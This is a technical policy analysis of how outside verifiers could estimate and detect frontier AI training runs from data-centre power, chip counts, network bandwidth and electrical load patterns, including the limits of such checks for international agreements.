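| Precision | 16 bits to 4 bits | 2.7 to 11 × 10^26 | 2.0 | 11% |
| Utilization | 20% to 40% | 3.6 to 7.2 × 10^26 | 1.4 | 3% |
| Duration | 30 to 260 days | 1.8 to 16 × 10^26 | 2.9 | 28% |
| Share of site | 10% to 100% | 0.5 to 5.4 × 10^26 | 3.2 | 32% |

The error factor is the distance from the middle of each range to either end, measured as a ratio. Multiplying all six together would assume that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they combine as

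total factor = exp √( (ln 1.4)² + (ln 2.7)² + (ln 2.0)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 2.9)² + (ln 3.2)² ) ≈ 7.8

The combined range runs from about 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of about 60. Its middle is about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the original example mainly because a run may use only part of the site. If each row's range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, the combined range has roughly the same chance. This assumes the rows are independent, which is not quite right, since not every chip can work at 4 bits.

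Knowing the site's IT power exactly would reduce the total uncertainty only from a factor of 7.8 to about 7.6, while knowing the chip type would reduce it to 6.0. Duration and share account for nearly 60% of the uncertainty, and the owner can change both without altering the building. The owner also chooses the precision and has some control over utilization. Together these four account for about three quarters of the uncertainty, and satellite images reveal little about any of them.

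The range for the share of the site is wide because sites differ in how much of their power goes to any one run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference, which would give training about a third of an average site's power. A single run's share can be much lower. In April 2026, Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). An even split would have given each model about 14% of whatever capacity the site was using for training.

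### Checking the formula against Grok 4

Grok 4 is a useful case because Epoch AI has estimated both its energy use and its FLOP. Epoch AI calculated the energy from the number of H100-hours (one H100 running for one hour):

246 million H100-hours × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 GWh

The factor of 2.03 covers the rest of the IT equipment, 1.2 is the PUE, and 0.75 is the ratio of average to peak draw during training. Epoch AI's published total is 310 GWh, about what 29,000 average American households use in a year. That total works out at 1.26 kW per chip.

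Dividing 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the same H100-hours gives 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or 29% of the H100's 8-bit peak. At 30% utilization, the formula would have given 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP, within about 5% of Epoch AI's figure.

This agreement is weak evidence because nearly every input is an assumption. The 700-watt figure comes from a data sheet, but Epoch AI had to assume which version of the H100 xAI used. It derived the H100-hours from what was known about Grok 3 and an assumed increase in scale, and it says xAI's public statements are often vague. The overhead and PUE are general values, and the estimate includes no meter reading from the run.

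The figures for Grok 3 are also hard to reconcile with those for Grok 4. A hundred thousand chips running for 120 days is 288 million H100-hours, so Grok 3 would have used more chip time than Grok 4 for less training compute. Perhaps Grok 3 used fewer chips on average, or ran for less than 120 days. Alternatively, xAI may have got two thirds more computation from each chip-hour with Grok 4, for example by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. If Grok 4 trained at 16 bits with 30–40% utilization, its H100-hours would give only 2.6 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

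Even an accurate H100-hour total would not be enough to determine how much power Grok 4's training run drew. According to EPRI, it is unclear how many chips at Colossus 1 were online during the run. The run would have taken 102 days with 100,000 chips, or 51 days at twice the power with 200,000, for the same total energy and FLOP.

### The largest known runs

By late 2026, Grok 4's training run was probably no longer the largest. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than 50 million times as many as for GPT-1. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10^19, so on these figures GPT-6 Astra took at least 9 × 10^26. The figures below for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 come from *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data.

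| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9 to 10 × 10^26 | unknown |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | probably 150 MW or more |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | unknown |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 110 to 150 MW |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 6 × 10^25 | unknown |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 43 MW |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 19 to 22 MW |

Where the table gives a range for power, the lower figure is from Epoch AI and the higher one is from EPRI. Some of the FLOP estimates are just as uncertain. EPRI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at around 2 × 10^26 FLOP, half the figure in the table, and called its own estimate uncertain.

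The list also depends on what companies disclose. The eight largest runs in *Power & grid demand* include none by Anthropic, and the only one by Google dates from 2023. When too little is published about a model, Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop* estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. That method may be reasonable for a database, but it can't be used to independently check an estimate from power.

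OpenAI may have trained its newest model at the first Abilene site. In March 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that the company was using the site to train what he thought would be the best model in the world. *GPT 6*, a page that collects such statements, identifies the model as probably GPT-6. The two buildings then in operation held about 100,000 GB200s. At 30% of their 8-bit peak, those chips would need 69 days to complete the published total of 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The site could therefore have completed the run by itself, although OpenAI may have used other sites too, and the published total may include later training.

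A developer's next model can also need less training compute than its previous one. GPT-5 used about a sixth as much as GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have required 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had continued its earlier pattern of scaling. An analyst who assumed in 2025 that OpenAI would use all its new capacity to train its next model would have overestimated that model's training compute by more than a factor of ten.

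### Forecasts of power per run

EPRI's forecast from August 2025 starts from a growth formula:

growth in power = growth in training FLOP ÷ (growth in duration × growth in energy efficiency)

With past rates this gives 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.3, so the power of the largest runs should slightly more than double each year. EPRI expected durations to grow more slowly than before, so developers would need to use more chips at once. It therefore forecast that power would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, from about 100 MW per run in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

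At those rates, the largest run in November 2026 would draw about 420 to 700 MW. The biggest sites, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, have grown well past that. Individual projects have been less predictable. EPRI listed Abilene at 1.2 GW for 2026, but it had about 880 MW by September. EPRI had no date for xAI's gigawatt site or for the full expansion of Amazon's Indiana campus, but both passed a gigawatt this year.

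The known runs have fallen behind the forecast. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data in *Frontier training power draw* still puts the record at just over 100 MW in August 2026. The chart can include only models with a power estimate, so it is weak evidence about the newest ones. The FLOP figures are more informative. EPRI assumed 4.2-fold annual growth, which would take the record from Grok 3's roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 to over 4 × 10^27 by October 2026. GPT-6 Astra was trained with less than a quarter of that.

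With GB200s at 30% utilization, a 100-day run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP needs only about 150 MW of IT power, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has. Companies may have completed larger runs without disclosing them. If they have not, much of the new capacity is going to inference, experiments and smaller runs, and the power of the largest site is becoming a worse guide to the size of the largest run.

The longer-term forecasts could still prove right. In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW in June 2030. Reaching that from Colossus 2's present size would take growth of about 60–70% a year, slower than the recent trend. They also expected power constraints to push companies to spread training runs over several locations.

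### A ceiling for a stated period

The most training a site can complete depends on both its capacity and the time available. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expresses capacity as the number of GPT-4-sized runs a site could complete in a month at 16 bits. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double the December 2025 figure by the end of 2026. At 30% utilization, Colossus 2's current estimated capacity is about 54 such runs a month. The same chips, working at 8 bits on a single model, could finish a run as large as Grok 4 in under a week.

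A safe ceiling has to use the high end of each range. For the 100 MW site with GB200s, that means 140 MW of IT power, 4-bit arithmetic throughout, 40% utilization and the whole site working on one model. The result is 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, nearly four times the central estimate. A verifier could defend the claim that the site is very unlikely to exceed this total, because the remaining errors concern equipment and engineering. The verifier would need separate evidence of how many chips worked on one model, and for how long, to defend the claim that the site had completed a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

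A ceiling is most useful at small sites. On the same cautious assumptions, a verifier could rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at a site with GB200s only if the site had less than 5 MW of IT power. To rule it out over a year, the limit would be about 1.2 MW. Each ceiling covers a single site, so if an owner can train one model across several small sites, the ceiling for that run is the sum of theirs.

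## Does the network show whether the chips can train one model together?

Whether a site's chips can work as one cluster depends on its internal network. Fast links between sites matter too, because they let several sites work as one.

### The layers of the network

During training, chips exchange gradients, parameters and activations (the intermediate results that one part of a model passes to the next). They exchange parameters because a large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds only a piece of it.

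| Layer | Typical bandwidth, each way | Main traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | 7.2 Tb/s per chip | Activations and partial results within a layer of the model |
| Between racks | 0.4 to 0.8 Tb/s per chip | Activations passed between layers, parameters, gradients |
| Between buildings | about 51 Tb/s per pair of fibers | Gradients |
| Between campuses | about 51 Tb/s per pair of dedicated fibers, or a few Gb/s over ordinary connections | Gradients, or occasional parameter changes |

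Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture* gives a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second for each chip within a 72-chip Nvidia rack, counting both directions. That is 7,200 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each way. Between racks, NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* gives 800 Gb/s per chip, a ninth as much. Racks with older network cards have half that.

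Developers divide the work to suit these speeds. Splitting a single layer among chips creates the most traffic, because the chips must combine their partial results for every layer of every batch. This work therefore usually stays within a rack. Placing different layers on different racks requires less bandwidth. Chips exchange gradients only once per batch, so this traffic is the easiest to send to another building or state.

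### The bandwidth two sites would need

Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a model with a trillion parameters, and each processes half of every batch. At 2 bytes per parameter, each must send the other 2 TB of gradients, or 16 terabits. If a batch takes 10 seconds, the average bandwidth in each direction is:

16 Tb ÷ 10 s = 1.6 Tb/s

If the sites exchange data only once every 100 batches, it falls to:

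16 Tb ÷ 1,000 s = 16 Gb/s

These averages assume that the chips keep computing while they exchange data. If they had to pause instead, and the owner accepted a 5% delay, the exchange would have to finish in half a second, which would require 32 Tb/s.

Even 32 Tb/s is modest for dedicated fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes that one pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 Gb/s, or 51.2 Tb/s. The 1.6 Tb/s version would use two of those channels. Distance matters little, since a signal needs about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km of fiber. Adding sites doesn't raise each site's traffic much either. If N sites pass their gradients around a ring, each sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients. That is 1 times the size for two sites, 1.75 times for eight, and never more than twice.

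Epoch AI also considered an extreme case, a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. The sites would form a 4,800 km ring and train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Neighboring sites would need a 6,000 Tb/s connection, which is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable but requires only about 120 pairs of fibers. The fiber and switches would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Exchanging data between sites would lengthen a 100-day run by at most 5 days.

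This design is theoretical, and Epoch AI expects developers to build the largest single campuses they can before trying it. More links mean more points of failure, and the owner needs permits in many places. Based on the calculation, though, distance and the price of fiber probably would not stop a well-funded developer from combining sites.

### What an outsider can see

The exchange of gradients inside a site leaves no trace outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic runs on the internal network, while external traffic, such as downloads of training data, is modest and intermittent. An owner could hide even the external traffic by disconnecting the training network from the internet.

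A company that leases out the fiber between sites could measure how much data crosses it, and regular bursts might suggest training. Newer software may remove that clue. To reduce peak bandwidth, Google's engineers now cut the model into 24 parts of similar size and send one after every step, which keeps the traffic nearly constant.

Purchases are more informative. To let every chip send data to every other at full speed, builders commonly arrange switches in layers, in a design known as a fat tree. With three layers, the number of switches is:

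5 × number of chips ÷ ports per switch

NVIDIA's current switch has 144 ports, so 110,000 chips would need about 3,800 switches. A verifier with the purchase records could check whether a site's network was large enough for training. A shortage of switches would be good evidence that the chips can't work together efficiently. A full set is weaker evidence, because owners like to keep their chips usable for any job, and some network designs need fewer switches for the same number of chips.

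A two-story data hall, which is easy to recognize from the air or in building plans, suggests that the owner wanted tens of thousands of chips to work closely together. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* explains that the company stacked the racks at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin on two floors to shorten the cables between them, because longer cables add delay. A single-story hall is not evidence of the opposite.

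New long-distance cables need trenches, often along highways, and permits. But the owner may not need new cables.

### Microsoft's and Google's linked sites

Microsoft has been unusually open about connecting its sites. In November 2025 it announced that its new Fairwater site near Atlanta was linked to the one in Wisconsin and to older AI supercomputers. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the two Fairwater sites roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, so a signal takes about 6 milliseconds each way. Microsoft explains in *Infinite scale* (2025) that it linked the sites because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility.

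Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, described the purpose more specifically in TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*: "It's a network of sites supporting that one job". This is promotional language, and it leaves open how many of the chips ever work on the same model. A verifier should still take seriously the possibility that the sites train one model together. On Epoch AI's estimates, the Atlanta site has 636 MW of IT power and the first Wisconsin building has 369 MW, for a total of about 1,000 MW, nearly as much as New Carlisle. If they do train together, a ceiling based on Atlanta alone would be more than a third too low.

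The fiber itself is harder to assess. Microsoft reports adding more than 120,000 "fiber miles" in a year, but the industry often counts each strand in a cable separately. If Microsoft does too, a single cable of about 170 strands between the two Fairwater sites would account for the whole figure. Mileage also doesn't determine bandwidth, which depends on the equipment at each end. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that some of the cables were acquired years ago and repurposed, so an outsider who watched only for new trenches and permits would have missed them.

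Google has published less about its links. It has data centers on both sides of the Missouri River, around Council Bluffs in Iowa and Omaha in Nebraska, and analysts often treat them as one system. Google does not appear to have disclosed the distance, capacity or purpose of any link between them. The best evidence that Google trains models across buildings is Epoch AI's report that the company split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby ones. If the Iowa and Nebraska campuses train models together, the 237 MW that Epoch AI gives for Google Omaha is only part of the power available for a training run.

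The chipmaker NVIDIA also tested a similar arrangement, training a model of 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

### Training with less communication

These systems need dedicated fiber because they exchange gradients after every batch. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo that exchanges data far less often. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it separately for many steps on its own data. It then calculates how far each parameter has moved:

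change at one site = parameters at the last exchange − parameters now

The sites average these changes, apply the average to the old parameters and continue from the new common copy. With 100 steps between exchanges, the sites send a hundredth as much data. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

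Later versions save more bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's latest version, in which sites no longer wait for one another. A central program merges whatever changes have arrived and sends the result back while the sites carry on training. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers, ordinary training needed 198 Gb/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while the new method needed 0.84 Gb/s, about 236 times less. Sending each part of the model only every 24 steps accounts for a factor of 24, and using 4 bits per number instead of 16 accounts for another factor of 4. The remaining factor of about 2.5 presumably comes from sending data while the chips work.

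The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States, over links that carried only 2 to 5 Gb/s (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training was about as fast as with all the chips in one data center, while ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a real project would have reserved bandwidth for the ordinary method.

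Groups outside Google have trained larger models. In *Import AI 418*, Clark (2025) describes DiLoCoX, a system whose developers reported training a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gb/s connections. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet, with volunteers who could join and leave freely. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200s, and an average of about 17 participants contributed to each exchange.

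Covenant compresses the data its participants exchange by a factor of 146. From each block of 4,096 changes, a participant sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and saves the rest to add to later exchanges. Each block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072. The participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds communicating, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

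The link speeds in the Covenant paper don't fit this timing. The paper gives 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, but a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 16 gigabits. Uploading it would take more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others would take ten minutes. The times would roughly match if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times faster. Even at that speed, an ordinary business connection could handle the downloads, which would need 4 Gb/s.

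In these three systems, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* argues that this excludes most volunteers, since eight B200s cost about $50 an hour to rent. Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026) instead divides the model among participants and sends compressed activations over the internet. In 40 days, 330 machines, most with consumer graphics chips, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

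### The cost in quality

Estimates of the loss in quality differ. Epoch AI concludes from earlier DiLoCo experiments that a developer who goes from one group of chips to eight would need 1.5 times as much training compute for the same result. Extending the pattern to 10,000 groups gives a factor of 6. By contrast, Google's 2026 experiments with eight groups found almost no loss on text. A 9-billion-parameter model scored an average of 68.0 with the new method and 67.8 with ordinary training. On image tasks, the new method scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower at all three model sizes tested.

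The two findings are closer than they look. In Google's tests, ten times as much training data raised a small model's text score by 6.7 points. At that rate, a penalty of a factor of 1.5 would lower the score by only about 1.2 points, and such scores easily vary by half a point or more by chance. Google's results suggest that the penalty is now below 1.5 for eight groups, but they can't rule out a smaller one. Covenant scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, but the two models used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slow links.

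All of these models are also small by frontier standards. Training Covenant took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, by the common rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 2,000 times as much. Nobody has shown publicly that low-communication methods work at that scale, though Google found that their performance relative to ordinary training improves as models grow.

### Does one site's power still limit a run?

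The main obstacle for volunteers training a model over the internet is finding enough chips, so Epoch AI expects their projects to stay behind the frontier this decade. This reasoning does not apply to a government or large company that already owns the chips and only wants to keep them in separate places.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP over six months needs about 12 MW of facility power at one site. If the owner split it among 1 MW sites, it would take about 22 of them, assuming the compute penalty grew as in Epoch AI's extrapolation. Each site would hold roughly 400 chips. A rack of 72 chips has about 14 TB of memory, so 400 chips would have nearly 80 TB, plenty for a trillion parameters and the extra numbers that training stores with them. The connection between sites could be 16 Gb/s, or 4 Gb/s with 4-bit compression.

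So an owner who used low-communication training would need almost twice the power but no large site and no special fiber. The calculation relies on methods nobody has demonstrated with models this large, and real penalties could be higher. A cautious verifier should still base any limit on the size of a run on all the sites the owner could connect, including any the verifier has not found.

Using these methods wouldn't be suspicious in itself, because they also reduce the time that large clusters lose to broken chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. Ordinary training made useful progress 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the broken chips, compared with 88% for training split across eight loosely connected groups. The method can also combine chips of different generations, which gives companies a use for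 older hardware. Companies therefore have good reasons to keep improving it, whatever happens with international limits.

### Limits on bandwidth as a treaty rule

Five of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on the bandwidth or delay of the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart propose slowing the links between groups of 128 chips, and expect that minor changes to existing technology would be enough. Inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring, but would not have to see the owner's code.

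Choosing the limit is difficult. If each group could send and receive only 100 Mb/s, an update for a trillion-parameter model, which is about 220 gigabits with Covenant's compression, would take 37 minutes to send. In that time, 128 GB200s at 30% utilization could process about 70 million tokens, or 180 steps of the size Covenant's participants used. DiLoCo has worked with longer intervals, although on much smaller models and without such heavy compression. The combined update coming back would need equally tight compression, which is harder to achieve. A limit of 100 Mb/s might therefore slow a forbidden run without preventing it.

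At 10 Mb/s, the interval would grow to about 1,800 steps, well beyond those in the original DiLoCo experiments. Generated text would still fit, since a group producing 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send only 3.2 Mb/s. But the bandwidth needed for serving and training would then differ by only a few megabits per second, and better compression could eliminate that difference.

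An operator could also object that serving a large model needs fast networks. A trillion parameters at 2 bytes each fill at least 11 chips, which must exchange activations for every token they generate. Groups of 128 chips would be large enough for this. Other common work would suffer, such as generating video, or having one group read long documents and pass its intermediate results to another group that writes the answers. Replacing the model would also be slow, since sending 2 TB at 10 Mb/s takes more than 18 days, so inspectors would probably have to supervise deliveries of new models on disks.

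Another problem is that some training now consists largely of inference, which a bandwidth limit would constrain much less than the kind of training it was designed to stop. To improve a model's reasoning, developers have it attempt many problems, score the answers and adjust the parameters to favor the better ones. Epoch AI describes a 2025 project, INTELLECT-2, in which the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model. The answers are text, so they would pass through a limited connection easily. The limit would slow the delivery of updated parameters, which the generating chips need from time to time, but these chips can work with a version several steps old.

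## Can the pattern of electricity use distinguish training from other work?

A meter can record both the size of a site's load and how it changes over time. During training, thousands of chips compute and pause together, so the load pulses. A fast enough meter can detect these pulses, but many owners now smooth them out to protect the grid.

### Why training makes the load pulse

In each training step, the chips process their shares of the batch and then exchange gradients. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that a chip draws close to its rated power while computing and can fall almost to idle power during the exchange. No chip can start the next step until all have finished, so their power use rises and falls together. In a recording from a large job on H100 servers, most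 of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. The swings can reach tens of megawatts at a single data center.

The chips also pause together to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the run can restart from. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) reports that measured chip power stayed steady during training but dropped quickly at each checkpoint. The readings were probably too infrequent to show individual training steps. A fault that stops the run causes a longer drop, because all the chips wait for the restart.

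Serving users (inference) is less synchronized than training, since requests arrive at different times and separate groups of servers handle them. If the load on each of 10,000 servers varied by 30%, their total load would vary by 30% when they varied in step but by only about 0.3% when they varied independently. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training.

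The load from inference should instead rise and fall with user demand over the day. This is a weak clue, because demand varies less for a service with customers worldwide, and an owner can run experiments during the quiet hours.

### Who could record each pattern

| Pattern | Timescale | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Under a second to tens of seconds | The operator, or anyone with a fast meter at the site |
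| Checkpoints | Seconds to minutes | The operator, or anyone with a fast meter at the site |
| Failure and restart | Minutes or longer | Also the utility, if the stop is long enough |
| Daily demand from users | Hours | The operator or the utility |
| Start and end of a long run | Days to months | The operator or the utility |

Choukse and colleagues write that utilities compare planned with actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A five-minute average covers 300 one-second training steps, which smooths out the power pulse from each step. To detect the pulse, a utility would need a meter that records at shorter intervals.

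Even a short average can hide the pulse. If a meter averages the load over τ seconds, the fraction of a swing at f cycles per second that survives is:

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

For a one-second cycle, averaging over half a second preserves 64% of the swing, and averaging over a full second removes it completely.

Satellites could not record the steps, because an ordinary image captures one moment and the cooling water changes temperature far too slowly to follow a one-second pulse.

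### Attempts to identify training automatically

The most direct approach uses sensors already in the chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, covering training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly labelled about 3% of other runs as training, so at a site with 10,000 separate inference jobs it might flag 300. Accuracy fell, sometimes sharply, when the researchers disguised the training.

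An owner who controls the software can also falsify these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, at 10 million readings a second. The method distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

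The probe cannot detect signals below 34 cycles per second, so it does not pick up the slow pulse of a large cluster. It mainly detects the chip updating the model's parameters, which has a distinctive electrical pattern. This is good evidence that training looks different at the level of a single chip, but Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, with models of at most 21 billion parameters. Monitoring a large site this way could take tens of thousands of probes.

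A single meter for the whole site would be far more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested that idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In their simulation, one main job, either training or inference, used 90% of the site's AI power, and small training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest.

The main difficulty is that a run's rhythm drifts, for example when one chip overheats and slows the rest. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method from passive sonar, which listens for the changing hum of a ship's engine. The software divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces and measures how strongly the load varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for a path through the pieces that stays on a strong frequency without jumping around:

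score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of pieces

A training run produces a high score because its rhythm changes gradually. Inference can produce strong frequencies by chance, but they seldom line up. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

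With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute period, a site without a main training run would cause about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. The researchers reduced this number by combining the evidence over time. Their combined test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. It also detected most of the disguised runs within a day, and the disguise that worked best made training much less efficient.

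These results are promising, though they depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training pulses follow published measurements, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), a study of grid stability, also mentions a lack of real-world data on the fluctuations.

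The frequency range that Kimpson and colleagues searched may also be too high for the largest runs. Choukse and colleagues report cycles as long as tens of seconds for some jobs, and a ten-second cycle has a frequency of 0.1 cycles per second, well below that range. A verifier could search lower frequencies with longer recordings, but nobody has shown how well that works on a real frontier run.

### Smoothing for the grid

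Utilities dislike the pulses because power plants and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can set off growing oscillations. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida whose output swung by about 200 MW caused oscillations that stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could produce bigger swings.

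Limits on such swings may become a normal condition of grid connection. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes proposed requirements that would limit the size of the swings at particular frequencies. To enforce these limits, a utility would need a meter fast enough to detect training, but an owner who complied would have removed much of the signal that reveals it.

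Owners can already smooth out the power pulses that training produces in several ways. One is software that gives the chips unnecessary calculations while they wait, which keeps their power use up. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that this completely removed the training pulses at a very large cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar system that the company tested on real training jobs. A flat load is therefore poor evidence that a site is not training.

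Newer Nvidia chips can also keep their own power above a chosen minimum. On the GB200, that minimum can be at most 90% of rated power, while short peaks can reach 110%, so swings of about 20% of rated power may remain, which a sensitive meter might still detect. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, this feature increased energy use by 10.5%, so it also makes total energy a slightly worse guide to how much training took place.

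Batteries can smooth the load without wasting energy, by charging while the chips communicate and discharging while they compute. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, where the pulse would still be visible. That is easy enough if one large battery serves the building. But Choukse and colleagues prefer a battery in each rack, and Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues built a 10 kW prototype of such a system (*EasyRider*, 2026). NVIDIA now includes energy storage in its GB300 racks. With batteries in the racks, a verifier would need meters there too, and even those would not reveal a pulse that software had removed within the chips.

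### Mixed jobs and reinforcement learning

Many sites run several jobs at once. In the simulations, the method still found a training run that used only a fifth of the AI power. But it would also find permitted training, and it could not determine how large each run was. It would therefore constantly flag a site that openly trains small models, and a larger forbidden run there might not stand out.

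Low-communication training would weaken the signal further. If eight equal groups of chips ran with independent timing, their power swings would partly cancel, and the combined swing would be about 35% as large as that of one synchronized cluster.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting practice problems, is harder to classify because most of the computing can be inference, as it was in INTELLECT-2. Power readings from a site that only generated answers might show no sign of training, even though the answers were being used to improve a model elsewhere. None of the three studies lists reinforcement learning among the types of training it tested.

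A site that isn't training models could also be mistaken for one that is. Kimpson and colleagues point out that processing a large batch of documents can repeat the same operations in a regular cycle.

### What a meter adds to a declaration

If a site's owner agrees to a power meter, some lies become much harder to tell. Suppose the owner of the 140 MW site declares 20,000 GB200 chips. With supporting equipment and a peak PUE of 1.4, those chips could draw at most about 58 MW. A steady reading of 90 MW would show that the site contains other equipment, though it might be ordinary servers. A meter could also disprove a claim that a hall was idle or that a long run had ended on a certain date.

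*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes going further, with a method it calls compute accounting. The owner declares every large job, and the verifier checks whether those jobs explain all the time the chips were active:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

For example, a site that runs 46,000 GB200s for 30 days uses about 33 million chip-hours. If the owner declares a single training run of 10^26 FLOP and the verifier assumes 40% utilization, the run would account for only 14 million of those chip-hours, leaving more than half unexplained.

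That may not be a violation. The numbers would also match if the run had used the whole site at 17% of the chips' 8-bit peak, the utilization Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 achieved. The verifier would have to establish why utilization was so low before accusing anyone. Assuming lower utilization from the start would cause fewer false alarms but leave more room for a hidden run.

The proposal includes two other ways to do the accounting. One is to estimate operations directly from energy:

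operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The conversion varies with the chip's temperature, numerical precision and type of work. A verifier could also run each declared job on similar chips and compare the resulting pattern with the meter's recording. This would catch an owner who declared inference but trained instead, unless smoothing had hidden the difference.

More precise measurement requires more equipment. A few standard meters might cover a whole data center, but they would also count the electricity used by cooling and everything else on the site. Measuring each chip avoids this problem but requires installing thousands of devices. One meter per rack would be a compromise. Inspectors would also have to check for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and the owner would want to examine the devices and make sure inspectors read them only on site.

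Power meters could not reveal which model a site was training, what data it used or whether the model was dangerous. An owner could declare the right amount of training and lie about its content. The proposal is meant to catch such lies by having trusted computers repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared run and compare the results. Meters could then help show that the declared work accounted for nearly all the computing, though a small undeclared job could still fit within the margin of error.

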